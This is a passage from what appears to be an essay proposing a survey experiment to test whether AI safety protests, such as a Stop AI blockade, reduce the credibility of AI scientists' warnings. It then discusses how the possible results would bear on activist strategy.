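That study looked at scientists who chose to be associated with protesters, while Leicht worries about people who didn't choose it. To test this, researchers could have each reader see one news story, about a lawful PauseAI march, a Stop AI blockade, the attack on Altman's home or something unrelated, and then show everyone the same warning from an AI scientist. Some readers would also see the scientist condemn the protesters, and others would see a critic call them all doomers. Readers would then rate how credible the scientist was and how likely a catastrophe seemed, and do so again a few weeks later. Each version would need roughly 800 readers to detect an effect as small as the one in Simpson and colleagues' climate experiment.

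If the blockade made the scientist less credible even when she had condemned it, Leicht would have a strong case for keeping away from activists. If she lost credibility only when a critic grouped her with the activists, safety groups would do better to focus on explaining how they differ from them. If her credibility stayed the same in every version, the main remaining question would be whether protests get more people to hear the warning. Researchers can't answer that with an experiment that pays people to read. They would have to survey the same people before and after a real blockade, as Social Change Lab did with Just Stop Oil, and the blockade would have to be far better known than any AI protest has probably been so far.
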